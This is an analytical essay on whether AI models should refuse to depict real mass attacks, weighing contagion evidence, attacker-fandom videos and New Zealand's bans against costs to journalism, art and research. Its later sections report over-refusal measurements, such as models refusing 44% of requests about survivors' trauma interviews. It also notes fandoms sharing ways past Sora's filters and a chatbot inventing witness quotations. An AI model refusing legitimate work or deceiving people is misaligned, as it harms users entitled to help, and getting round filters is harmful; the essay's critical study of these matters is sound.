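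Such a study would also take decades. If leaving out names prevented one in five public mass shootings in the United States, researchers would need nearly 40 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if nothing else affected the rate.

The proposal is still reasonable for news organisations. They can usually leave out a name without weakening the story much, and the Roseburg attacker's writing shows that at least some attackers notice who becomes famous.

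### New Zealand's bans

New Zealand went beyond asking journalists for restraint and banned both the Christchurch video and the attacker's written statement. The Chief Censor called them in for classification the day after the attack. The Classification Office says it announced the ban on the video on 20 March 2019 and the ban on the text three days later. The censor told people with copies of the text to destroy them, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Alleged Christchurch attacker's manifesto banned*. Researchers and journalists can apply for exemptions.

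The bans later covered new works as well as the originals. Later in 2019 the censor banned a video game based on the attack, in which the player is a killer who mostly murders defenceless people, according to TVNZ's *Chief Censor bans two terrorist publications including video game*. In 2022 the office banned a film that reused much of the footage while a narrator claimed that the attacks were fabricated, as it explains in *Video featuring footage from March 15 Mosque attacks permanently banned* (2022). The game glorifies the attack, and someone might now ask a generative model to help make something similar.

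None of this removed the footage from the internet. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), reported that people were still sharing it nearly three years after the attack. In 2023, the Department of Internal Affairs found that 54% of the links referred to its investigators related to Christchurch. The share was still more than a third in 2024, when people referred 974 links (RNZ, 2025).

These figures count what people reported to investigators, so they don't show how much footage was in circulation. A falling share could mean the footage was becoming rarer, or that people were reporting more of other things. Removal rates are similarly limited. The Department of Internal Affairs' *92% of violent extremist content removed following DIA intervention, new report shows* (2026) says platforms took down 92% of the violent extremist content that investigators identified in 2025, but nobody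 knows how much investigators missed.

The bans may still have made the footage harder to come across by accident. They did not keep it from one teenager in New Zealand, but they helped police find the teenager. Newsroom's *NZ teen arrested with trove of violent sexual and terrorist content* (2024) describes an investigation that started when a platform noticed the teenager uploading the Christchurch footage. The teenager had become radicalised online while their family thought they were playing games.

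No one knows whether the bans prevented any attacks. New Zealand has so few attacks that a decade without one would be weak evidence that a ban worked, and a national ban could not stop people abroad from watching. The men who attacked Poway, El Paso and Buffalo after Christchurch all lived in the United States. The Buffalo attacker, who had found the full Christchurch video online, struck three years after New Zealand banned it.

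### How refusal by a model differs

In 1987, Viennese newspapers controlled most of what the public learned about suicides on the subway. Readers could not look up the details online, so once the newspapers stopped reporting these suicides, few people outside the families and the subway staff would have heard of them. A model's refusal affects only one request, and the user can take it to another tool or watch existing footage.

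News also reaches people who did not ask for it. Someone in a suicidal crisis might open a newspaper for the football results and see a front-page story about a death. Editors' restraint protects that reader. A person who asks a model to depict a massacre already knows about it, so a refusal would mainly protect other people who might otherwise see the depiction. Generated depictions are therefore more comparable to news when they spread than when they are used privately.

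A single newsroom has a similar problem to a single model. KUOW's *The rules of journalism*, an ethics column about the American broadcaster NPR, points out that if one newsroom withholds an attacker's name, the public will still learn it. Restraint could work in Vienna because the press acted together. Developers could try to do the same, and they have more control than editors in one respect. A developer can apply a rule to every user at once, whereas press guidelines depend on thousands of journalists remembering and accepting them. But the Christchurch coverage suggests that wide agreement achieves little if the exceptions attract much of the audience.

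Most guidelines also differ from refusal because they cover how journalists should report a death, for example without the method or a sensational headline. Lankford and Madfis propose keeping nearly the whole story. The equivalent for a model would be to write the requested scene without naming or flattering the attacker. Vienna is the main exception because the press there agreed not to report cases at all. It is therefore hard to tell whether more careful stories would have worked as well.

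Not everyone who meets an obstacle finds a way around it. Cox and colleagues reviewed studies of physical barriers at places where many people had killed themselves. Eight studies checked whether suicides then increased at other places nearby, and seven found no increase. The exception was a bridge in Toronto, where suicides fell from about nine a year to none but rose elsewhere in the city. Cox and colleagues suggest that barriers give people in a crisis time to reconsider.

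A refusal is a much weaker obstacle. The alternative is a few seconds away instead of across the city, and an interest in a massacre may last for years, so a short delay is less likely to end it. Some people will still give up, but the effect of a refusal also depends on what the others do. Suppose a model refuses ten people who ask for a clip that celebrates an attacker. One gives up, four make the clip with another tool, and five watch old footage. Nine of the ten have still watched something about the attack, but other people can now find four new clips instead of ten.

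## Generated depictions of real attacks in use

Clips that celebrate attackers already circulate, and some of their makers use generative models. The fullest account is *Close to the Edge*, published in April 2026 by the network-analysis company Graphika. Its analysts monitored two overlapping groups between November 2025 and April 2026. One was the Edgesphere, an international subculture whose members use ironic humour to disguise their breaking of taboos. The other was the violent part of the True Crime Community, the largest attacker fandom. Most of the videos they found were on TikTok and X.

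Some of the videos re-enact attacks, including Columbine. Others celebrate the number of dead. In one, the Christchurch attacker plays a DJ set in front of a mosque while fireworks form the number of people he killed. Many present attackers as cute or romantic, showing them putting on make-up, playing with animals or falling in love with each other. The romantic videos regularly got thousands of views and likes. Some have a voice track that excuses or praises the attack.

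Much of this material glorifies attacks without showing any violence, so a filter that checks for blood and weapons would let it through. To catch the DJ video, a filter would have to recognise the man and the mosque, or identify what the number refers to.

Graphika's analysts looked in communities they already monitored and published the videos that illustrated their points. These examples show that people make these depictions and that some of them spread. They don't show how common the depictions are, because anyone who searched the fandom's hashtags would find striking examples whether the fandom had made 300 videos or 300,000. The analysts don't estimate how many such videos exist, how many people made them, or what share of the fandom's posts they account for.

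Graphika's report has less evidence on whether the videos change what anyone does. It concludes that they normalise violence and "may encourage others to commit violence". On the report's scale, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It rates it very likely that users will take their ways around filters to other tools, but gives no likelihood for the encouragement of violence. "May" fits the evidence, since the analysts read posts and did not track what viewers went on to do.

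The comments suggest how the videos might influence viewers. Some fans who are too young to remember the attacks that interest them wrote that the videos helped them feel closer to the attackers and made them "real". Identifying with someone in this way is one proposed explanation for imitative suicide. But the commenters were already fans, and feeling close to an attacker is very different from planning an attack.

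Other videos ridicule attackers who killed nobody. That ridicule could push someone who is planning an attack and wants the fandom's approval to try to kill more people. The videos would then affect how deadly the attack was, even if he had decided on it for other reasons.

### Dancing attackers

*An 'Ode to Violence'* (Lucini, 2026) describes a simpler type of video, made with Viggle AI, an app that animates a still picture with movements from a template. The app launched in March 2024 and has more than 40 million users. Lucini and two colleagues found people using it to show attackers dancing at the sites of their attacks, usually with the number of victims on screen. The format appeared among the far right, the attacker fandom and supporters of jihadist groups. Some makers took requests for videos of particular killers.

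Lucini's team accepts that these videos do not explicitly incite murder, but argues that they make violence seem normal. This is a reasonable reading, though the team did not measure anyone's attitudes.

The comments on some TikTok videos are more useful for the question of imitation. Viewers asked which attack the video was about, and commenters directed people to information about the attackers. TikTok shows people videos they did not search for, so a popular clip can reach a 14-year-old who has never heard of the attack. Nobody has reported how many of the viewers who asked read more, or what they did afterwards.

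Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings* reports on a test by Ekō, a consumer watchdog, which used teenagers' accounts to obtain videos of school shootings from OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. The test showed that the filters could fail, but not that teenagers were making such videos. A video of a school shooting also need not depict a real one.

Graphika found that the communities it studied relied heavily on Sora for lifelike videos and shared ways of evading its filters. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close Sora. Graphika had already seen some users start using other Western and Chinese generators, and expected the closure to reduce this content only in the short term.

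That forecast matters for refusal because closing a tool is a stronger measure than refusing some requests. If the same people soon made the same videos elsewhere, one developer's refusals would probably do little to stop them. But Graphika did not count the users who moved. The most committed makers are the easiest to see on a new tool, while someone who made two videos out of curiosity and then stopped would not appear there.

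### Recreations in games

Supporters were recreating attacks before video generators worked well. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, looks back at its 2021 study in *It is still shockingly easy to find terrorist content on TikTok* (2023). Over three months, ISD found 30 TikTok videos that supported the Christchurch attack. Thirteen contained material the attacker had made, and three recreated the attack with video game footage. The sample is small, but it shows what people used when they could not easily generate a video.

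Fans have continued to recreate attacks in video games alongside generated video. They build the sites of attacks in Minecraft and Roblox, games in which players make their own worlds, and post recordings of themselves playing. In *The Virtual Recreation of Extremist Violence on TikTok* (2026), the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), an American campaign group, describes videos made with BONELAB, a virtual-reality game, that reproduce the weapons, locations and neo-Nazi symbols of white supremacist attacks. TikTok removed 37 videos and seven fandom accounts after GPAHE and a Greek human rights group reported this material, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026).

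The player of a virtual-reality recreation physically acts out the killings, while the viewer of a dancing clip only watches. If rehearsal makes an attack more likely, the recreations are more worrying than the clips, though there is no good evidence on whether it does. A generative model could make such games easier to build, but people have already built some without one, and refusal would not remove those.

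### The fandom and its violent minority

The True Crime Community has no membership list, and people use the name loosely. Smith, Cadenhead and Broekaert (2026), in *True Crime Community*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, divide it into four tiers:

1. People who follow real crimes as a hobby, through podcasts, documentaries and case files. The great majority never go near extremism.
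2. Fans who admire or feel attached to particular killers. They make art, stories and edits (short montages set to music), and they produce most of the visible content.
3. Small, often closed groups that overlap with extremist networks, in which some members urge others to attack.
4. An "extremely small subset" who commit violence.

Graphika places the users it studied between the second and third tiers. They are more extreme than the average fan, so their videos may not be typical of the wider fandom.

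Herberhold (2026), in *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’*, sorts members by behaviour instead. She is a social worker who treats young people at risk of violence and has monitored the fandom for more than three years. Her "Romanticizers" have crushes on attackers and often state in their profiles that they do not condone violence. "Idolizers" approve of the attacks, imitate the attackers' style, and share dancing videos and similar edits. Some would like to attack but lack the capability. "Identifiers" feel inspired and able to carry out an attack. The model is meant to help professionals decide whom to worry about. It can't show how often an Idolizer becomes an Identifier, or whether making videos is related to that change.

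Herberhold also says that many members are a greater danger to themselves than to others and have a history of self-harm, eating disorders or suicide attempts. A request for a flattering picture of an attacker may therefore come from someone who needs help but has no wish to hurt anyone.

Smith and colleagues counted 21 attacks and plots linked to the fandom in 2024 and 2025, nine of which were foiled. The incidents involved 23 perpetrators or would-be perpetrators with a median age of 17, and 23 people died. ISD's *Memetic violence* (2025) gives a separate count, which an April 2026 update put at nine or more attacks and 16 disrupted plots since the start of 2024. Both counts are minimums, because news reports often don't mention the fandom and police keep many details secret.

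Nobody knows how many people belong to the fandom. The 23 would be about one in 430 if it had 10,000 active members, or one in 4,300 if it had 100,000. Either rate would be far above that among teenagers in general, though more than 99% of members would have done nothing of the kind.

A high rate does not show that the fandom makes people violent. ISD linked nearly all its suspects to the fandom through what they had posted or shared about earlier attackers. A teenager already planning a massacre is likely to post such things, so he may join because of his plans. ISD also reports that many participants beg others not to attack, partly on moral grounds and partly because they fear bans and police attention. Even so, the fandom guarantees a potential attacker an audience.

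Smith and colleagues also see clustering in their data, and take it as evidence that one fandom attack inspires the next. But with 21 incidents in two years, six or seven of the 20 gaps between them would be two weeks or shorter by chance alone. ISD, whose data overlap with theirs, says that trends over time are hard to determine.

The individual connections are better evidence. The person who attacked a school in Nashville in January 2025 had idolised the person who attacked a school in Madison, Wisconsin, a month earlier, and the two had been in contact online. When the Madison attacker posted a last photograph from a school toilet, an account connected to the Nashville attacker replied, "Livestream it." Influence and selection are hardest to separate in cases like this, where two people with similar interests have found each other. But the reply was explicit encouragement, and it can be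 explained without any generated video.

Making depictions may matter more than watching them. Riedman argues in *Algorithmic extremism with AI-powered radicalization tools* that children earn respect in the fandom by posting fan art of school shooters. Smith and colleagues likewise observed that some users have status because of their striking edits. An isolated teenager who posts a popular video gains friends who share an interest in mass murder. This fits Langman's view that the Sandy Hook attacker's forum mattered mainly for the company it gave him. If so, refusal would remove an easy way to get noticed, although fans can also earn status by writing up cases or cutting old footage to music.

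### Recent attacks

The clearest copying in recent fandom attacks involves real material. The attacker at a school in Evergreen, Colorado, in September 2025 tried to recreate a picture the Madison attacker had posted. A student who bombed his school in Jakarta that November posted what looks like an imitation of her toilet photograph. ISD says fans often value journals, family photographs and details of clothing at least as much as footage of the attack. A model can imitate such things, but the imitation is presumably worth much less to a fan who collects originals.

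The case closest to the concern about depictions is an attack in Fagersta, Sweden, on 21 August 2026, in which an 18-year-old man with a sword killed a 17-year-old student at a school and injured three other people. According to ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, he ran a TikTok account that paid tribute to mass killers. Ynet also reports that about 20 minutes before the attack, he posted a picture of the sword and told his followers there would be no more videos. One of the account's videos referred to another Swedish school attack, in Trollhättan in 2015, in which a masked man with a sword killed three people (Taipei Times, 2026). Ahlander (2026), in *Swedish police probe online networks after teenage girl killed*, reported for Reuters that police were investigating whether the suspect had been involved in online communities that promote school violence.

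A man who made videos glorifying attacks later carried out one himself, and his weapon and target matched those of the Trollhättan attack, which he had made a video about. That attack very probably influenced the form of his own. It is much less clear that making the videos influenced his decision to attack, because the account was only a month old and he may already have been planning when he opened it. It is also unclear whether he used a generative model for any of the videos, and a montage of news photographs would have served the same purpose.

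*The True Crime Community (TCC)*, a guide from the ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremism, mentions a May 2026 attack on a mosque in San Diego. The attackers knew the fandom's culture and seem to have engaged with its content, but they did not identify as members. This is weaker evidence than Fagersta, because a great many young people on TikTok could have seen the same content.

The attack at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 often comes up in arguments about AI and violence. An 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself, and her motive remains unclear. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a lawsuit, she used the chatbot as a "pseudo-therapist" and described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI did not alert the police, and says it found no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for doing so. She had also played a Roblox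 game in which the player is a shooter in a shopping mall. Herberhold does not describe the game as a recreation of a real attack and cautions that playing it is not in itself a sign of danger.

Herberhold thinks she probably belonged to the fandom. Two months after the attack, ISD reported no fandom-linked attacks so far that year, but its list may have covered only the United States.

These facts concern conversation with a chatbot rather than depiction, as does the case of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, writes that he allegedly had long conversations with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon most effectively. Nothing known about either case suggests that a rule against depicting real attacks would have changed it.

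Generated depictions of the Tumbler Ridge attacker appeared only after the attack, when fans made videos of her dancing in front of the school. In March 2026, police arrested a Florida teenager for allegedly plotting to kill a classmate to bring the Sandy Hook attacker back to life. Graphika found a generated video, also made afterward, in which the Sandy Hook attacker tells the teenager he wants nothing to do with her.

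No one has established that a generated depiction influenced an attacker in any of these cases. But lifelike generators are new, and investigators may not yet look for generated videos on a suspect's phone or recognise them when they see them.

### Why counting attacks would take a century

No study appears to have measured attacks after exposure to generated depictions, and such a study would have great difficulty finding an effect. Suppose these depictions raise the rate of mass killings by 10%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise by comparing equal periods before and after the technology arrived. The number of killings they need in each period is roughly

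*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/1.1) ÷ (ln 1.1)² ≈ 1,650*

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting to detect a real effect four times in five. The last term is the size of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Because this term is squared, halving a small effect roughly quadruples the number of killings needed to detect it.

The United States has a mass killing about every 12.5 days, or 29 a year. At that rate, 1,650 killings take about 56 years, so the researchers would need 56 years of data from before generated video and another 56 from after it. Gun laws, policing, counting methods and everything else that affects the count would have to stay the same throughout.

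Even this is optimistic, because a 10% rise in all mass killings would be a very large effect. Most American mass killings have no connection to attacker fandom. If one mass killing in 50 came from the fandom and generated videos doubled the number that did, the national total would rise by 2%. Detecting a 2% rise would take more than 1,300 years of data on each side of the comparison.

Researchers could instead count attacks linked to the fandom. Smith and colleagues' data include 12 completed attacks in two years, or six a year. At that rate, they could detect a doubling with about four years of data from before generated depictions arrived and four from after, which is at least possible to collect. But researchers have only recently started to look for these links, so their count would probably rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same. ISD has already retrospectively added three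 earlier plots to its list. Generated depictions also didn't arrive on a single day, so there is no clear boundary between the two periods.

### What researchers could measure

Outcomes more common than attacks would be much easier to study. One is recruitment, or whether people who see a generated video of an attacker go on to follow fandom accounts or search for more. Showing such videos to teenagers as an experiment would be wrong, but a platform could stop recommending them to a randomly chosen half of its users while its moderators caught up, then compare the two halves. If 2% of users who no longer got the recommendations started following the fandom, compared with 2.4% of those who still got them, about 21,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A large platform could reach that number very quickly.

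Expressions of intent are rarer, as Moonshot's search data showed. If one viewer in 10,000 later made a search expressing a wish to cause harm, a study would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate. A platform could still run a study of that size, though many people who type such things don't mean them.

Researchers with archived posts could also count generated videos of attackers each week before and after Sora closed, and check whether the makers moved to other generators, went back to montages or stopped posting. The results would show how far other material replaces what models refuse to generate, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

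For individual cases, the best evidence is probably on seized devices and in developers' records, because a generative model can leave a dated log of each request. Investigators could see whether an attacker asked for depictions before he began to plan, and whether his searches for weapons increased afterwards. For comparison, they would also need the records of fans who made similar requests and never hurt anyone. Some of this evidence may disappear when a company deletes a dangerous user's account. Herberhold recommends that platforms temporarily freeze such accounts and contact the police before deleting them.

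## What refusal costs news, art and education

Nobody has shown that a generated depiction led to an attack, so refusing to depict attacks may prevent very little. Whether refusal is still worthwhile depends on what reporters, writers, teachers and others with good reasons to depict attacks lose by it.

### News and official accounts

After an attack, reporters have to explain where people were, what they could see and how long help took to arrive. Photographs rarely show all this, so graphics editors draw maps, floor plans and timelines.

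A reconstruction can also challenge an official account. In February 2020 a gunman murdered nine people in a racist attack in Hanau, Germany. Some of them died in a bar where, according to survivors, the emergency exit was usually locked. Prosecutors closed an inquiry into the exit, partly because they could not establish that the victims would have escaped through it. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London that builds digital models of violent events, then used security camera footage to trace how people in the bar moved. It concluded that they would have had time to escape if the exit had been open.

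An image generator would have been useless for this because the finding depends on where each person really stood, and a generator fills gaps with plausible inventions. For the same reason, a newspaper has hardly any honest use for a realistic generated picture of a massacre. Language models are more helpful because they can turn measurements into a diagram, write the code for a timeline or summarise thousands of pages of trial evidence, much of which describes killings in detail. Refusing to produce text and diagrams therefore hinders news organisations more than refusing to produce realistic pictures.

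Researchers who study terrorism have similar needs. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) tested models on sorting news reports of terrorist attacks, which researchers do by hand to build databases. The models worked well as assistants to the human coders but not as replacements for them. A model that declined to read about attacks could not assist with this work.

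### Whether seeing attacks changes public action

If depictions help the public understand attacks and respond to them, refusal also harms civic life. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) examined up to 40 American shootings, depending on the measure. After heavily publicised shootings, searches and discussion increased on both sides of the gun policy debate, but petition signatures and donations to campaign groups rose only for gun control. Shootings that got little publicity had little or no effect.

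The timing of shootings is more or less random with respect to politics, so this is good evidence that they caused the surges. It is weaker evidence that publicity caused them, because the shootings that get the most coverage also tend to be the most shocking. More petitions may not lead to new laws. Reny and colleagues cite earlier research that found American states loosened their gun laws after public mass shootings.

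The study measured publicity, not pictures. After the 2022 attack on a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, some journalists argued that newspapers should print photographs of the dead children to force lawmakers to act. Psychologists interviewed by Mic warned that this might traumatise people without having the intended effect. One of them, Dana Garfin, said her data linked more graphic images of blood and bodies with acute stress, and with problems at work and in social life months later. (People who are already distressed may also look at more of these images.)

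Any effect such photographs could have would depend on their being real. A generated picture of dead children would prove nothing to a sceptical lawmaker, so refusing to make one loses little of this benefit.

### Films, plays and scripts

The Norwegian film *Utøya: July 22* (2018) follows a teenage girl through the 2011 attack on a summer camp, in a single shot that lasts about as long as the attack. The attacker hardly appears. *Polytechnique* (2009) recreates the murder of 14 women in Montreal in 1989. Neither film needed a generative model, but someone writing a similar film today might use one to draft dialogue or sketch a storyboard.

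In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who tried writing with language models complained that the models did filtering they wanted to do themselves. A comedian may begin with offensive material and then cut or soften it, but a filter can stop the process at the start. Someone writing a massacre scene may work similarly, and may have to write a version that makes the attacker too sympathetic before finding one that does not. A model that refuses such drafts is less useful to these writers, although they can still write the drafts themselves.

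Filters have had trouble with violent fiction for years. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT could write television scripts from summaries of real episodes. According to Penn Today, OpenAI's moderation system flagged scripts for violence very often, especially those for crime and horror shows. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* reports that ChatGPT also declined to write a script based on an episode of *Game of Thrones*.

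Those models are now out of date, but newer ones still refuse some harmless fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested tools for designing interactive stories. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 misclassified four creative prompts as dangerous requests about computer security. Some of the refused requests succeeded on a later attempt. None of them involved a real attack, though the hospital map, like a newspaper's floor plan, would have shown a building and a route through it.

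A model can tone a scene down instead of refusing it. The system in *One Sentence, One Drama* (2026), which makes short films from a one-sentence idea, has instructions to keep a death or injury's role in the story but show it with restraint. This rule would barely affect a scene about two survivors in a storeroom, but it would considerably limit a writer who wants readers to understand what a bullet does to a body.

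Some refusals might even help writers. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) collected the reactions of 22 creative writers to refusals of harmless requests, on the theory that an occasional refusal could make them think about how much they rely on AI. That is a reason to let writers opt in to refusals, but it does not justify refusing their violent scenes in particular.

### Testimony, teaching and training

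Teachers of atrocity history often rely on survivors, who are dying. The USC Shoah Foundation has recorded long interviews with Holocaust survivors, and its software matches a pupil's question to something the survivor said in the interview. A generative model could instead make up an answer in the survivor's voice, but the pupil could not know whether the survivor would have said it.

Generated material is easier to defend when survivors direct it. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) cites a project in which Holocaust survivors used AI imagery to preserve their stories. A survivor may remember a room that nobody photographed, and if a model refuses to draw it because the request mentions a massacre, no archive can supply the picture.

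Most police training and most exercises for teachers can use an invented building. Since Columbine, for example, American police forces have taught officers to confront an attacker at once instead of waiting for a specialist team, and an instructor can teach this with a made-up school. A real attack is more useful when the lesson is about a particular mistake, as in Uvalde, where officers waited more than an hour to confront the attacker.

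*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how refusal affects testimony. It asked two language models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violence in and around Washington, DC. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, usually because of the violence the men described but sometimes because of slang or swearing. The reason given in some refusals was that the content "promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were victims describing their own injuries. For some of the men, the models ignored up to 65% of what they had said.

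It is less clear whether refusals damaged the findings. Runs with more refusals did not find fewer of the themes that human researchers had identified, and the best runs found all 11. Each interview was about 11,500 words long, so a theme that the models missed in one passage could come up again in another. But a man may describe the most important event of his life only once, and a model that refuses to process that passage could miss it.

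The models were small versions of Meta's Llama from 2024, and larger or newer ones might refuse much less. Zhu and colleagues chose models they could run on the university's own servers, partly to keep the interviews confidential. Other researchers with sensitive testimony and little money may have to do the same.

### Measuring over-refusal

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of over-refusal in image generators. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and a separate set of harmful ones. The table shows how often each system refused the prompts about violence.

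| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| DALL-E 3, on the ChatGPT website | 34.0% | 69.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| DALL-E 3, through its programming interface | 15.0% | 53.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.5% | 1.5% |

FLUX refused nearly everything violent, and Stable Diffusion refused almost nothing. Only the other systems treated harmless and harmful prompts very differently. DALL-E 3 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often on the website as through the programming interface, which suggests that refusals depend on a company's choice of filter as well as on the model.

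These rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse to depict real attacks. The systems are now old, and the researchers ran FLUX at its least tolerant setting. They also kept only the prompts that another model had often refused, so ordinary requests would presumably be refused less often. The harmless prompts about violence include fireworks in Minecraft and a bloody dagger in a production of *Macbeth*. A realistic photograph of a crime scene with a body counts as harmful, so the benchmark would score a system as correct for refusing a similar picture to a journalist or a lawyer.

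The closest test to depicting real attacks is probably the one in *Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025). In March 2024, the researchers asked image generators for professional photographs of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns under attack, occupied or liberated. Midjourney, an American generator, refused none of the requests. Kandinsky, from a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, refused 49% and would not respond to any prompt containing the word "Ukraine". The prompts named real places in a real war, but they did not ask for killings, victims or attackers. Kandinsky's refusals also look more like political censorship than caution about violence, though users would struggle to tell the difference.

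Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4%, and 81.5% of those (roughly 60 articles) were flagged for violence. The articles flagged for violence included an account of human rights abuses in Turkmenistan and a biography that mentioned a fatal car crash. GPT-4.1 also refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. The refusal message gave the article's length and detail as the reason, but the model repeated longer articles on other subjects.

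These low averages could hide a high refusal rate for massacres. Suppose 100 of the 3,121 articles were about mass killings, and a model refused 20 of them but nothing else. It would have refused a fifth of the articles on mass killings, yet its overall rate would be 0.6%. Something similar happened in *ConsistencyAI* (2025), where only 95 of 37,500 queries failed, but 71% of the failures concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. (All of those came from two models by the French company Mistral, and some may have been technical errors.)

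Refusals can also be unpredictable. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned news headlines about politicians into 400 image prompts and sent them to three companies every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17%, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. Across the three companies, only three prompts were blocked in all 18 weeks. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a prompt, it blocked a close paraphrase only a quarter of the time. Its system also rewrote prompts to remove politicians' names, so a user could receive a picture of somebody else. For a news organisation, that could be worse than a refusal, because an editor in a hurry might not notice the change.

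More recent tests cover other subjects, but they show how much current models differ. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests about subjects such as race, religion and jobs, while GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of prompts about biological research, including 92% of the harmless ones, and Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1%. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals fell in later versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen but rose in later versions of Google's Gemma.

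None of these tests included requests to depict named massacres for a newspaper, film or lesson, so nobody knows how often models would refuse them. Even a modest refusal rate would disrupt a long project. If a generator had an independent 15% chance of refusing each request, an artist who needed 20 storyboard pictures would have a 96% chance of at least one refusal. If the refusal rate were 1.2%, that chance would be 21%.

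### Invented pictures of real victims

The strongest objection to generating these depictions for education comes from the people who preserve the historical record. In 2025 the Auschwitz Museum found that a Facebook page called "90's History" was copying victims' names, dates and life stories from its posts and adding generated portraits. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reports that the page replaced a grainy photograph of a Dutch woman deported in 1942 with a polished image, and invented a birthday scene with a cake for a murdered French boy.

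In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the Auschwitz museum said of AI images of victims, "It's not education, it's a form of aestheticized distortion". A museum spokesman also warned that invented images could encourage Holocaust denial, JNS reported in *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims*. About 40 German memorial sites, archives and museums made a similar argument in an open letter in January 2026, Amateur Photographer reported.

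A Holocaust denier could point to a fake picture and suggest that the genuine ones are fake too. The harm does not depend on how sympathetic the picture is, and a convincing portrait may do more damage than a crude one. None of these institutions measured whether the images changed anyone's beliefs. DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025) reports that many users can tell the images are fake, but experts warn that some users are deceived.

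The museum's objection is separate from the argument about imitation, and it applies to different pictures. A video of an attacker dancing with a number over his head may appeal to his fans, though it deceives hardly anyone. A tender portrait of a murdered child can falsify history but is unlikely to inspire an attack, so a developer that worried only about imitation would allow it, along with much else that the museum condemns.

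Generated text can falsify history too. In September 2023, Makhortykh and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in three languages. No application answered more than about half of the questions accurately in any language. More than half of Bard's answers contained inventions, including quotations from witnesses who never existed. Current models are far more capable, so these rates are out of date, but inventing a witness is a serious error even if it happens rarely.

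Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that models should decline questions when they lack the information to answer properly. This is a good reason to refuse, but the loss would fall mostly on people whose suffering is less well documented. The applications they tested did best on general questions about the Holocaust and worst on atrocities against Ukrainians. When asked about those atrocities in Ukrainian, ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers. A model that refused whenever it lacked enough information would have told Ukrainian speakers the least about these atrocities, although refusing would still have been better than giving false answers.

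### Labels instead of refusals

A label could let people make these pictures without deceiving anyone. Research described by the University of Chicago recommends that AI companies use warnings instead of outright blocks where possible.

Labelling AI-generated pictures does not resolve every objection to them. In 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch used generated pictures to illustrate police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests. Amnesty said this protected protesters from being identified, and text on the pictures disclosed that AI had made them. Photojournalists and others still objected. Real photographs of the protests existed, the generated ones got details such as the uniforms wrong, and critics feared that governments could more easily dismiss genuine evidence from an organisation that also published fake images. Amnesty removed the pictures.

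AI labels can also be missing or removed. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found that some fake photographs of children who died in concentration camps carried an AI label, but many did not. Anyone who copies a picture can also crop out its caption. A drawing is safer in this respect because it still looks like a drawing without its caption, and it would serve most of the teachers and storyboard artists described above.

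Labelling a video as generated is a reasonable alternative to refusal when the danger is deception, provided the label stays attached. It isn't a reasonable alternative when the danger is that viewers will admire and imitate an attacker. A label does almost nothing to prevent this, because fans who share a flattering video of an attacker already know that it is generated.

### Who bears the cost

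Refusal prevents less harm when other material is easy to find, but it also causes fewer problems for legitimate users, because a film-maker can hire an illustrator and a teacher can use an archive. Substitutes don't serve everyone equally well, though. A fan who wants to feel close to an attacker can watch almost any video about him, whereas an editor needs a correct plan of one particular building by the evening.

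Large newspapers employ people to draw diagrams of attacks. A local paper with four reporters might have to pay a freelance artist for two days, and would probably publish the story without a diagram instead. A student may not have time to read 3,000 pages of court records without a summary. An independent film-maker may need a cheap storyboard to raise money for a better one. Some of these people could run a model with few restrictions on their own computer, but that takes equipment and skill, and a committed fan of an attacker may be more willing than they are to make the effort.

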